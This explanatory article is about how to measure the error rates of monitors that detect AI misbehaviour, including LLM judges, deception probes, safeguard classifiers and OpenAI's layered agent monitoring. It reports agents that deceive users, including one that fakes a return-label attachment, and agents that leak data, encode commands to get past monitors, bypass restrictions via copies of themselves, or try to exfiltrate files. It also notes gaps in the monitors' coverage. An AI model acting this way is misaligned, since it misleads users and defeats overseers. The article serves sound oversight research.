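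They warn that the area under the precision-recall curve can also favour groups with a high base rate, since those groups have more of the high scores. In a simulation of two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, choosing changes that improved this area helped the 5% group much more. Results on real data were mixed where the groups' base rates were similar, and the effect was mild overall.

The recommendation about harmful misses doesn't work well when misbehaviour is very rare. In the earlier example, even when a miss was treated as being as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the best false positive rate was only 3.6%. Most of the ROC area comes from much higher false positive rates, at which nobody would run the monitor. Supporters of precision-recall curves are right that low false positive rates deserve more attention, but precision-recall area isn't the only measure that can emphasise them.

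Richardson and colleagues suggest a partial ROC area, which covers only false positive rates up to a limit such as 10%. It distinguished detectors like A and B in their simulations and didn't change with the base rate. Van Calster and colleagues reject partial areas because no principle of decision-making determines the limit. They defend the full ROC area as a measure of how well a detector ranks cases and recommend reporting it with a calibration plot and the net benefit.

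A developer who knows roughly where the threshold will be can report the true positive rate at the false positive rate that threshold produces, but this is hard to measure precisely. *Resolving power* (2023) notes that precision-recall curves are imprecise when samples are small and positives are rare. Estimates at the far left of an ROC curve, where false positive rates are lowest, have a similar problem. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a test on 1,000 harmless transcripts will produce one false alarm on average.

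## How are error rates measured when few cases are checked?

A transcript can count towards an error rate only after someone has established its true state, and nobody has time to read a million transcripts. Developers will usually start with the alarms, which need reading anyway. In the running example, reviewers who read all 10,890 alarms would find 900 cases of misbehaviour and 9,990 false alarms. That gives a precision of 8.3% but neither error rate, because both denominators include unread transcripts.

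The next table shows what the error rates would be for different numbers of missed cases among the 989,110 unflagged transcripts.

| Missed cases | Base rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09% | 100% | 1.00% |
| 100 | 0.10% | 90% | 1.00% |
| 900 | 0.18% | 50% | 1.00% |
| 9,000 | 0.99% | 9% | 1.01% |

The alarms look the same in every row. If the developer is sure that misbehaviour is rare, the false positive rate is close to 1% however many cases the detector misses, but the true positive rate could be almost anything.

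### Reading some of the unflagged transcripts

Reviewers can correct this by also reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts. A 5% sample is about 49,500 transcripts, and they should expect it to contain about 5 of the 100 misses. If they find 5, they multiply by 20 to estimate 100 misses in all, which gives an estimated true positive rate of 900 / (900 + 100), or 0.90.

The estimate is imprecise even after this much reading. At the usual 95% confidence level, a count of 5 misses is compatible with an expected count from 1.6 to 11.7. Scaled up, that is between about 32 and 233 misses, and a true positive rate between 79% and 97%. Reading four times as many transcripts would narrow the range for the true positive rate to about 85% to 94%.

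A small sample makes the estimated true positive rate less reliable than it looks. If the reviewers read only 1,000 unflagged transcripts, they have a 90% chance of finding no misses and estimating a true positive rate of 100%. If they find one miss, it counts as 989 misses in the estimate, which drops to 48%.

### Verification bias

If a developer labels all the alarms but only 5% of the other transcripts, error rates calculated directly from the labelled transcripts will be wrong because unflagged transcripts are underrepresented. The calculation would give a true positive rate of 900 / 905, or 99.4%, and a false positive rate of about 17%. Medical researchers call this verification bias, and it arises whenever a test result affects who gets the definitive diagnosis.

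In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Most of those with abnormal scans have a biopsy, but few of the others do.

| Scan | People | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

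Among people who had a biopsy, the scan's sensitivity is 50 / 55, or 91%, and its specificity is 35 / 60, or 58%. The standard correction, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983, assumes that among people with the same scan result, cancer is as common in those without a biopsy as in those with one. It scales up each row, as in the last column. This lowers the sensitivity to 67 / 117, or 57%, and raises the specificity to 91%.

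Harrell remarks in *Clinicians’ Misunderstanding of Probabilities Makes Them Like Backwards Probabilities* that these corrections cancel out. In this example, the chance of cancer after an abnormal scan is about two-thirds both among people who had a biopsy (50 / 75) and after scaling up (67 / 100). A doctor who wants only P(present | evidence) can therefore skip the correction.

But de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, note that this works only if the scan result alone determines who is checked. If doctors also send people for a biopsy because they can feel a lump, those they check are more likely to have cancer than others with the same scan result. This also biases the estimated probability of cancer given a scan result, and the simple correction with it. Similarly, reviewers who open unflagged transcripts mainly when a user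 has complained will find more misbehaviour than they would in a random sample, and scaling up their count will overstate how much the monitor misses. De Groot and colleagues recommend recording whatever might have influenced the choice of cases, so that a statistical model can allow for it.

The correction also depends heavily on the few misses that reviewers find. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%, and with one it would have been 87%. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in a published study of a cervical cancer test, which had no false negatives and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single false negative would have cut that figure to 70%. A heart study with 32 false negatives was much more stable, and its sensitivity of 65% would have moved by only three points if there had been 25 or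 40.

Some studies check almost nobody who tests negative. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) analyses a trial that gave 403 men three screening tests for prostate cancer and offered a biopsy to anyone with a positive result. 220 men were negative on all three tests and had no biopsy. Only one other man was negative on all three, and he had a biopsy because software had detected a lesion on his scan. Begg and Greenes's method would apply his result to the other 220. Day and colleagues repeat others' advice to check a random sample of the people who test negative.

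Checking unflagged cases by a cheaper method causes a different problem, because that method may not find the detector's misses. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of whether people who can fully extend an injured elbow can safely skip an X-ray. The researchers planned to X-ray people who failed the test and telephone the others a week or so later, X-raying only those who still had certain problems. But 181 people who passed the test had an X-ray anyway. Judged by X-rays alone, a pass was less reliable than the study had reported and fell short of the 97% the researchers wanted. A developer who has experts read the flagged cases and a cheap language model check the rest takes the same risk.

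### Estimating how common a behaviour is

Developers often want to know how common a behaviour is rather than how good the monitor is. The alarm rate is a poor estimate of this. In the running example, it is 1.089%, almost eleven times the base rate.

The formula that gave the hospital's pneumonia rate for January corrects for the monitor's errors:

base rate = (alarm rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

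*Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) presents this formula, which epidemiologists call the Rogan-Gladen estimator. For the monitor, it gives a prevalence of (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.1%, which is correct.

Suppose the true false positive rate is 1.05%, but the developer's test measured 1%. With the same alarm rate, the base rate is 0.039 / 88.95, or 0.044%, less than half the developer's estimate. If the false positive rate were 1.1%, the formula would give a negative base rate. Ausvet's online calculator, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, warns that such a result is inconsistent with the assumed error rates. An error in the true positive rate matters much less. If that rate were 80% instead of 90%, the estimate would rise only to 0.11%.

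Rare behaviours are hard to count this way because nearly all the alarms are false, which makes the estimate a small difference between two much larger numbers. To measure a false positive rate of 1% to within 0.05 percentage points, a developer needs about 150,000 harmless transcripts. Estimating the base rate to within a tenth of its value would take almost five million of them.

Reading the traffic itself is far more efficient here. The reviewers who read every alarm and 5% of the other transcripts, about 60,000 in total, have already counted 900 cases, and only the number of misses is uncertain. They estimate 32 to 233 misses, which puts the base rate between 0.093% and 0.113%. The Rogan-Gladen formula is more useful if nobody can label transcripts from the new population, or if the behaviour is common.

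OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.01% of messages contain possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on estimates for such rare behaviour, and that its own figures may change materially. It also says that catching a useful share of these conversations means accepting some false positives.

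The post doesn't give the error rates behind the estimates, but a hypothetical example supports the warning. Suppose a detector catches 90% of messages that show signs of psychosis and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. If 0.01% of messages show such signs, about eleven out of twelve flags would be false. If the false positive rate were really 0.11%, an estimate that assumed 0.1% would put the share of messages showing signs at about 0.02%, twice the true figure. Ruling out an error that small in the false positive rate would take hundreds of thousands of labelled messages.

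### Correcting language-model judges

The Rogan-Gladen formula is now also popular for evaluating language models. Developers often use one language model as a judge to mark another model's answers, and report the share it marks correct. Here "present" means that an answer really is correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both apply the formula to such judges.

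Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. The raw score, which is the share of answers the judge accepts, is too high for a model that is right less than 75% of the time and too low for a better model. The researchers estimated the judge's error rates from 200 human-labelled answers and used them to correct its raw score on 1,000 others. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, but intervals around the raw score almost never did, except at a few values of the true accuracy.

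An alternative is to measure how far the judge's score is from the truth on labelled answers, then subtract that difference from its score on new ones. This works only if the same share of answers is correct in both sets. If 25% of the labelled answers are correct, the simulated judge scores them at 45%, 20 points too high. If half the new answers are correct, the judge scores them at 60%, and subtracting 20 points gives 40%. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives the correct 50%, from (60% − 30%) / (90% − 30%), because it uses error rates given the true state.

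Human labels may still be better used to measure accuracy directly. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone, assuming that the judge can mark an unlimited number of answers. A judge that correctly marks 90% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones gives a more precise estimate only if the true accuracy is between 17% and 83%. A judge that is right less than about 85% of the time never does. For something with a base rate of 0.1%, the judge would have to be right more than 99.9% of the time in both states. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough, though one was on an easier benchmark.

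If the developer can choose which cases to label, Lee and colleagues' formula shows how many to take from each true state. For the monitor in the running example, it gives about 29 harmless transcripts for every bad one, because errors in the false positive rate affect the estimate much more.

Using measured error rates to correct a detector's results on new cases assumes that the rates are the same for those cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether points made by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 others, and the researchers used these rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. They acknowledge that they assumed constant rates. The false positive rate is also uncertain, because 3 errors in 94 are consistent with a rate anywhere from about 0.7%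 to 9%. If the model called 10% of pairs similar, the corrected share could be anything from about 1% to 11% from this uncertainty alone. The researchers included the uncertainty in both rates in their intervals.

Using one set of error rates to compare two models is even riskier. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and model B 65%. The judge accepts 40% of wrong answers from both, but accepts 80% of A's correct answers and only 75% of B's, perhaps because B's explanations are less clear. The judge's raw scores are 64% for A and 62.75% for B. If the developer measured the error rates on A's answers and uses them for both models, the corrected scores are 60% for A and 57% for B, so B appears worse than A even though it is better.

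Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data. The true difference between two models was positive, but a correction that used the same error rates for both models gave a negative difference with high apparent confidence. The gap between a judge's true and false positive rates can vary a lot between the models it judges. For biology questions, one judge had a gap of 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Since the formula divides by this gap, any mismatch in error rates has a much larger effect when the gap is small.

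Fiedler recommends measuring the gap separately for each model before sharing error rates. In simulations, a method that used new labels for each model was much more reliable. This matters when a developer uses one monitor to check whether a new AI system misbehaves less than the old one. If the new system's misbehaviour is subtler, the monitor will catch less of it, and the developer may conclude that the new system misbehaves less.

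### When the reviewers make mistakes

So far we have assumed that the reviewers' verdicts are correct, but every reference standard contains some errors. Experts often disagree. OpenAI found that psychiatrists and psychologists agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable.

Suppose the reviewers mislabel 5% of bad transcripts and 5% of harmless ones, and that their mistakes are independent of the monitor's, given the true state. The next table shows the error rates they would measure for the monitor in a test with equal numbers of bad and harmless transcripts, and on ordinary traffic if they read all of it.

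| | True rate | Measured on an even mix | Measured at a base rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 90% | 85.6% | 2.7% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 5.5% | 1.0% |

On the even mix, both rates look worse than they are. Of 1,000 transcripts labelled harmless, 50 actually contain misbehaviour, and the monitor flags 45 of these, which are wrongly counted as false alarms. On ordinary traffic, the reviewers label 50,900 transcripts as misbehaviour, but only 950 actually contain it. The monitor correctly leaves most of the others unflagged, and the reviewers count each of those as a miss.

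Even much smaller reviewer error rates can distort the estimate from the 5% sample. If reviewers wrongly mark one harmless transcript in 1,000 as harmful, they will report about 54 misses instead of 5, and the estimated true positive rate will be 45%. A second, more careful reading of those 54 transcripts takes little time and would remove most of the false misses, but it would not recover any real misses that the reviewers overlooked the first time.

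Reviewers who make the same mistakes as a monitor can also make it look better than it is. If they overlook the subtle misbehaviour that the monitor misses, it will appear to catch everything. This could easily happen if they see the monitor's verdict before giving their own, or if the reviewer is a language model similar to the monitor.

Sometimes two reference standards define the true state differently. For appendicitis, a laboratory can examine the appendix for inflamed cells, while follow-up shows whether the patient gets better without surgery. The laboratory finds more cases, but the patient's recovery may be more relevant for some decisions. De Groot and colleagues, who give this example, recommend reporting error rates separately for each standard.

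### Can two detectors replace a reference standard?

In 1980 Hui and Walter showed how to estimate error rates without knowing the true state of any case. Their method, an example of latent-class analysis, applies two detectors to two populations with different base rates. The six unknowns are the two base rates and each detector's true and false positive rates. In each population, the researcher counts how often both detectors alarm, how often only the first does, and how often only the second does. These six numbers are just enough to solve for the unknowns. One population would give only three numbers for five unknowns. The solution also requires assuming that the detectors are better than chance, because swapping "present" and "absent" would fit the counts equally well.

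The method assumes that the error rates are the same in both populations and that the detectors' errors are independent given the true state. The second assumption often fails. In the earlier example, two monitors that were both prone to false alarms on file deletions both flagged 5,805 transcripts, of which 4,995 were harmless. If their errors had been independent, they would both have flagged only about 100 harmless transcripts, so the method would count most of the rest as misbehaviour. It detects whatever makes both detectors alarm together, which may not be what the developer is looking for.

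Error rates are easier to estimate when the verdicts on alarms are trustworthy. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited* covers the case where everyone takes two tests and only people with a positive result get a definite diagnosis. Suppose two monitors each catch 90% of 1,000 cases of misbehaviour, with independent misses. Reviewers who read every alarm, but no unflagged transcripts, will find 810 cases that both monitors caught and 90 that only the second caught. The first monitor therefore caught 810 of the second one's 900 cases, or 90%, which is its true positive rate.

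This estimate is too high if the monitors tend to miss the same cases, and the error grows as their misses overlap more. For example, if the second monitor catches 900 cases, including 50 of the 100 that the first misses, then the first catches 850 of those 900, and its estimated catch rate is 94%.

### How many known cases are enough?

A detector that makes no errors in a test may still have an error rate above zero. If its error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after a test with no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The next table gives the approximate number of test cases needed to support different claims, including when some errors occur.

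| Errors in the test | To claim a rate below 10% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 47 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 63 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 105 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

To claim a true positive rate above 90%, a developer needs at least 30 known cases of misbehaviour, and the monitor must catch all of them. To claim a false positive rate below 0.1%, the developer needs at least 3,000 harmless transcripts. Extra cases of one kind can't make up for a shortage of the other, so a total test size of 3,030 is of little use unless readers also know how many cases were of each kind.

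These are minimums, and a good detector can easily fail such a short test. A detector with a true miss rate of 5% would catch all 30 cases only about a fifth of the time. If the test had 105 cases and allowed up to five misses, the same detector would pass a little over half the time.

The cases must also be independent. Three thousand transcripts from 30 users, or 300 rewordings of one harmful request, provide much less information than the same number of independent cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* calculates its intervals by resampling whole papers instead of single pairs, because pairs from the same paper tend to be alike.

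Known positives are harder to get than known negatives. At a base rate of 0.1%, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 random transcripts to find 30 cases of misbehaviour. Using only misbehaviour that the monitor has already flagged would guarantee a measured detection rate of 100%. Developers can write or provoke examples instead, but these may be easier or harder to catch than real misbehaviour.

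### Reading where misses are more likely

Reviewers can find more misses for the same effort by concentrating on suspicious transcripts. Suppose scores, user complaints or a second monitor identify 20,000 of the unflagged transcripts as borderline, and these contain 80 of the 100 misses. The reviewers read a quarter of the borderline transcripts and a fiftieth of the rest.

| | Unflagged transcripts | Read | Misses found, on average | Each stands for | Estimated misses |
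|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 20,000 | 5,000 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| Other | 969,110 | 19,382 | 0.4 | 50 | 20 |

Each weight in the fifth column is one divided by the transcript's chance of being read. The reviewers would find about 20 misses in the 24,382 transcripts they read. Without the weights, they would conclude that there were about 830 misses in total, which would put the true positive rate at 52% instead of 90%. The weights make the estimate right on average. Its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary between samples, is about 35 misses, compared with 44 for the simple 5% sample, which requires twice as much reading.

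Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the transcripts that looked safe. About two times in three, the reviewers will find no misses among them and estimate about 80 misses in total, but finding one would add 50 to the estimate. Reading 19,000 of these transcripts usually turns up nothing. If the developer skipped them all, however, it would have to assume that they contained no misbehaviour, because a transcript with no chance of being read can't be given a weight. That would be especially unwise if the scores came from the monitor under test, because the misbehaviour it is worst at detecting may have the lowest scores.

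OpenAI's LASER tool combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to choose valuable data for safety evaluations. Sampling of this kind also helps find failures to fix, and in that case the weights may not matter. In its post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI reports that a new version of GPT-5 behaved as desired in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, compared with 27% for the previous version. The company chose these conversations because they were likely to cause bad responses, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The test is good evidence that the new version is better on hard cases, but it can't show how often ChatGPT's users get a bad response.

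## How accurate are monitors of AI behaviour?

The monitor in the running example catches 90% of misbehaviour and raises an alarm on 1% of harmless transcripts. Those figures are invented, and most real monitors with published error rates do worse. The published rates are also hard to compare, because researchers test monitors on different material and count different things as misbehaviour.

Some monitors read only the text that passes between the user and the AI system. An input classifier scores a request before the system answers it, for example by how likely it is that the user wants help with a cyberattack. An output classifier scores the answer, alone or together with the request. In tests of these classifiers, the true state is usually a label on the text. A prompt is labelled an attack because somebody wrote or collected it as an example of one.

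Probes read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the standard method, in which researchers record the model's activations at one layer on labelled texts and fit a logistic regression that predicts the labels. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. But a probe learns to detect whatever the labels mark, so one trained to detect false statements may not detect deception.

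A second language model can also act as the monitor. It reads the transcript, including the system's tool calls and sometimes its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts), and gives a verdict. Kramár and colleagues point out that this could double the cost of running the system if the monitor is about as capable as the system.

A monitor that reads too little of the record may see no evidence of misbehaviour. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent whose user wanted it to forward a friend an email with a return label attached. The attachment was unreadable. The agent wrote its own text file, gave it the label's filename, sent it, and told the user that it had sent the printable label. That message looks wrong only if the monitor compares it with the earlier tool output.

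### Language models as monitors

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 language models as monitors in *AutoMonitor-Bench*. They collected 1,505 examples of misbehaviour and paired each with a harmless response to the same task, for a total of 3,010 cases. Each monitor read a task and one response, then judged whether the response contained misbehaviour. The true state came from a different source in each of three categories.

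| Category | Cases | What counts as misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and permission violations | 1,172 | The reply to a harmful request that human annotators had liked less, or the insecure version of a program |
| Sycophancy and bias | 962 | A wrong answer that a model gave after a misleading hint, when it had answered correctly without the hint |
| Specification gaming | 876 | A response that, in the view of two annotators, aimed at apparent success and defeated the purpose of the task |

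The labels for harmful requests are probably the weakest. People who liked one reply less than another didn't necessarily think it was misbehaviour.

Yang and colleagues report miss rates and false positive rates, which don't depend on the even mix of good and bad cases. The next table lists the overall error rates of four monitors that had to answer yes or no, along with their precision at three base rates, calculated with Bayes' theorem.

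| Monitor | Miss rate | False positive rate | Precision at 50% | Precision at 1% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 32% | 67% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 67% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 36% | 70% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 64% | 1.8% | 0.2% |

An alarm from any of these monitors roughly doubles the odds of misbehaviour. If 1,000 of a million transcripts contained misbehaviour, Gemini 2.5 Flash would flag 850 of them and about 360,000 harmless ones.

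These four models are old and cheap by the standards of late 2026, and Yang and colleagues mostly chose monitors that cost less than $10 per million output tokens. Across all 22 monitors, miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Monitors with lower miss rates tended to have higher false-alarm rates (correlation −0.54).

Changing the prompt mostly moved the threshold. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had to quote evidence for its verdicts, its miss rate fell from 15% to 7%, but its false positive rate rose from 36% to 58%. Under the usual assumption of normal curves with equal spread, its d′ fell from 1.39 to 1.27, so it was no better at telling good responses from bad ones. Yang and colleagues draw the same conclusion about prompts in general. Qwen3-14B is an exception, since asking for evidence lowered both its miss rate (from 30% to 20%) and its false positive rate (from 39% to 36%).

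Error rates also differ by category. DeepSeek-V3 missed only 1% of safety violations but flagged 47% of the harmless responses in that category. All four monitors had their lowest false positive rates on sycophancy, from 14% to 25%. They missed between 24% and 49% of the real cases, but their flags were stronger evidence of a real case than in the other categories, with likelihood ratios from 2.8 to 4.2. The ratios for specification gaming were only 1.3 to 1.6.

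Training can make a monitor much better at detecting one kind of misbehaviour. Yang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on examples of secure and insecure code. On new examples of the same kind, its miss rate fell from 15% to 0.3% and its false positive rate from 40% to 3%. If 1% of the code were insecure, its precision would rise from about 2% to 26%.

The same monitor's miss rate rose from 43% to 90% on specification gaming in code, which was not in this training data. Yang and colleagues treat this as a failure to generalise, which is fair if the aim is to catch gaming. But the false positive rate also fell from 47% to 1%, so the likelihood ratio of an alarm rose from 1.2 to about 10. After training, the monitor raised far fewer alarms about gaming, whether or not gaming had occurred. A reader who saw only the miss rate might conclude that the monitor had just become worse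 at recognising gaming.

### Probes for deception

To find out how often agents mislead their users, Zhang and colleagues ran nine models on 477 versions of everyday tasks such as returning a purchase or sorting email. Each version puts the agent under some pressure, such as a service quota or a threat to its future use. Gemini 3.8 Flash then voted three times on whether the agent's report materially misled the user, given what the agent had seen and done. That verdict is the true state in this test, and the agent's intentions play no part in it. (Whether anyone can label deception reliably is a problem of its own.)

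Zhang and colleagues used these verdicts to train probes for three forms of deception: false claims, concealment and evasive wording. The probes read the activations of one open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, while it processes transcripts of the other models' work. Like a monitor that reads transcripts, they therefore don't use the activations of the model that did the deceiving.

Such a probe scores every piece of the agent's text and gives the whole run the highest of those scores, so a longer run has more chances to trigger it. The runs averaged 16 turns. If a detector had a 2% chance of a false alarm on each harmless turn, independent of the other turns, it would raise at least one false alarm in 28% of harmless 16-turn runs. Readers therefore need to know whether a false positive rate is per turn or per run to interpret it.

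*Pre-Crime for Agents* tested probes on agents that sometimes leaked information. On test runs of the model Qwen3-32B, the paper's probe caught 82% of the calls that leaked something, with a 95% interval from 67% to 91%. The researchers had set the threshold to flag about 5% of calls in control runs. If that false positive rate held and 1% of calls were leaks, 14% of flagged calls would be real leaks.

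With the threshold set so that about 5% of control runs had at least one alarm, the probe caught only about a third of the leaking runs before the first leak. If 1% of runs contained a leak, about 6% of the runs with an alarm would actually contain one. Someone who wants to stop a leak needs these figures, because an alarm on the fifth leaking call in a run comes too late.

Precision also depends on which model the probe monitors. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of deceptive runs, while Claude Opus 5 had no deceptive runs among those with a clear verdict. If a model never deceives, every alarm about it is false, however good the probe is. A single precision figure for all nine models would therefore be a poor estimate of the probe's precision on any one of them.

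Deception may also be too varied for a single probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) analyses 2,000 probes and challenges the assumption that a universal deception detector exists. On one dataset, choosing a probe that matched the type of deception raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.374 to 0.697. A score of 0.374 is worse than chance, since the probe tended to score honest cases above deceptive ones.

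The second figure is better but still modest. If the scores follow normal curves with equal spread, a detector with an area of 0.697 catches about 5.5% of deceptive cases at a false positive rate of 1%. If 1% of all cases are deceptive, only about 5% of the cases it flags would be deceptive. The paper suggests that matched probes can reduce the burden of false alarms. This is plausible, but an organisation would need to know in advance which types of deception to look for.

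*Telling FIBS* (2026) trains more flexible probes on a wide range of falsehoods and reports that they are highly effective on models that lie about a hidden goal, where earlier probes had failed. It also notes that direct comparisons between probes and monitors that read only text have had mixed results. The choice between them may therefore depend on cost and the kind of deception, and a developer can use both.

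### Safeguard classifiers in production

Kramár and colleagues' probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini. Google DeepMind used the researchers' findings when it deployed such probes in public versions of Gemini. The true state is whether a prompt came from a collection of attacks or one of harmless prompts. The researchers measured false positive rates on four kinds of harmless prompt and miss rates on five kinds of attack.

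| Harmless prompts | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Short prompts unrelated to cyberattacks | Short attacks |
| Short prompts that resemble attacks | Attacks spread over several turns |
| Conversations of several turns that resemble attacks | Attacks inside long prompts |
| Long prompts from random traffic | Known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards |
| | Attacks that an automated search produced |

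Separate false positive rates for different kinds of harmless prompt are more useful than one pooled rate, because the mix of prompts varies between companies. Suppose a hypothetical probe flags 5% of harmless prompts that resemble attacks and 0.1% of other harmless prompts. At a company where 1% of harmless prompts resemble attacks, the probe's false positive rate is 0.15%. At a security firm where 20% do, the rate is 1.1%.

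The tests also included kinds of prompt that the probes had not seen in training. Probes trained on short prompts worked poorly on long ones, where one standard design raised too many false alarms. Kramár and colleagues found that training on long prompts took more than ten times the resources for similar results. They instead designed a probe that picks out the highest-scoring parts of a prompt rather than averaging over the whole prompt, so that a short harmful passage still counts in a long document. This helped with long prompts but did not fully solve the problems with jailbreaks or multi-turn conversations.

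The researchers minimised a weighted sum of error rates, which doesn't give precision, the share of alarms that are correct. If one in 10,000 requests to a production classifier is an attack and the classifier catches 90% of attacks, its false positive rate must be below 0.009% for at least half of its alarms to be correct. By the rule of three, a developer would need to test about 33,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms to support a claim that the rate is that low. The rate can be much higher if an alarm only sends the request to a second model.

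Anthropic uses a similar arrangement, in which probes screen everything and a language model checks what they flag. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), Anthropic's classifiers score the request and the answer together, while Google DeepMind's score only the request. Anthropic's classifiers are meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Because the two companies' classifiers target different content and score different text, their error rates would not be directly comparable even if both companies published them in the same form.

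According to the same review, Anthropic had strong results in red-teaming, where testers try to get harmful answers past the safeguards, but known jailbreaks still succeed more than 1% of the time against all of Google DeepMind's methods. Both results are about misses and give no information about false alarms. They come from people trying to avoid detection, so they are probably a harsher test than ordinary misuse.

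### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

OpenAI has said more about how its monitors work than about how often they are wrong. In March 2026 it described using GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor its employees' coding agents. The monitor read everything an agent saw and did, including its chain of thought, and covered 99.9% of this traffic. People reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes. The monitor found agents that had encoded commands to get past monitors, called other copies of themselves to bypass restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had not detected any real case of sabotage or scheming.

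The monitor also flagged every incident that employees had reported on their own, a true positive rate of 100% among incidents that people noticed. This rate estimates P(alarm | present and noticed), which can be much higher than P(alarm | present).

Suppose agents misbehave 100 times, and employees notice 20 of these cases because something visibly broke. The monitor catches all 20, but only 40 of the other 80. Its true positive rate is 60%, but measuring it only on the cases employees noticed would give 100%. This estimate would be reliable only if employees were as likely to notice the cases the monitor misses as the ones it catches. That seems unlikely, since blatant misbehaviour is easier for both to spot.

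The monitor also flagged behaviour that nobody had reported, so employees do overlook some cases, but this doesn't show how many cases both they and the monitor overlooked. The number of reports also matters. Catching all of 30 reported incidents would support a true positive rate above 90% for incidents of that kind, but catching all of five would support only a rate above about 55%.

In August, OpenAI was adding classifiers that read activations and automated investigators that work in several stages, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. By the end of October, the company had a four-layer system, which *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes. NDTV Profit and Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) give the details.

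| Layer | Detector | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes | The model's internal activations |
| 1 | A reviewing model | The agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use |
| 2 | An investigating agent | The agent's whole history, with the option of running code to check evidence |
| 3 | A further automated investigation, for sensitive work | Transcripts compared with network logs, other system records and past incidents |

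OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much misbehaviour as possible, even if that means more false alarms. This makes sense for the first of several detectors in series, because later detectors can dismiss a false alarm but can't catch a case that the first one misses. Suppose 0.1% of activity is misbehaviour, and the probes catch 95% of it while flagging 10% of harmless activity. Fewer than 1% of their flags would be correct, but the reviewing model would have to read only about a tenth of the traffic.

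OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag. Diario TI reports that the company is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. The sample adds little protection by itself. If the probes catch 90% of cases, the sample raises the share that reaches the reviewing model to only 90.5%.

The sample is mainly useful for estimating how much the probes miss, but it can also reveal a new problem. If agents misbehaved 60 times in a way that the probes never flag, there would be a 95% chance that the sample included at least one case. The reviewing model would still have to recognise it, so the estimate leaves out any misbehaviour that both the probes and the reviewing model miss. OpenAI also audits its current internal traffic, which might reveal some of that misbehaviour.

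OpenAI doesn't use the probes on the reinforcement learning runs that train its most advanced models or on the internal traffic of Codex, its coding agent. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' "sensitivity", which could mean either that they would flag too much of this work or that they would miss too much. The work goes straight to the reviewing model, which checks it at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. So the probes' error rates, and the 5% sample used to measure them, don't apply to some of the company's most sensitive activity.

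False alarms still limit what OpenAI can do with the final alerts. Diario TI reports that only alerts about the training of its most advanced models can wake an employee at night. Alerts about most other work reach people only in office hours, and the company has switched off alerts for internal Codex traffic. The most urgent alerts usually reach staff within 15 minutes. Some can pause the work automatically, and OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause it if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

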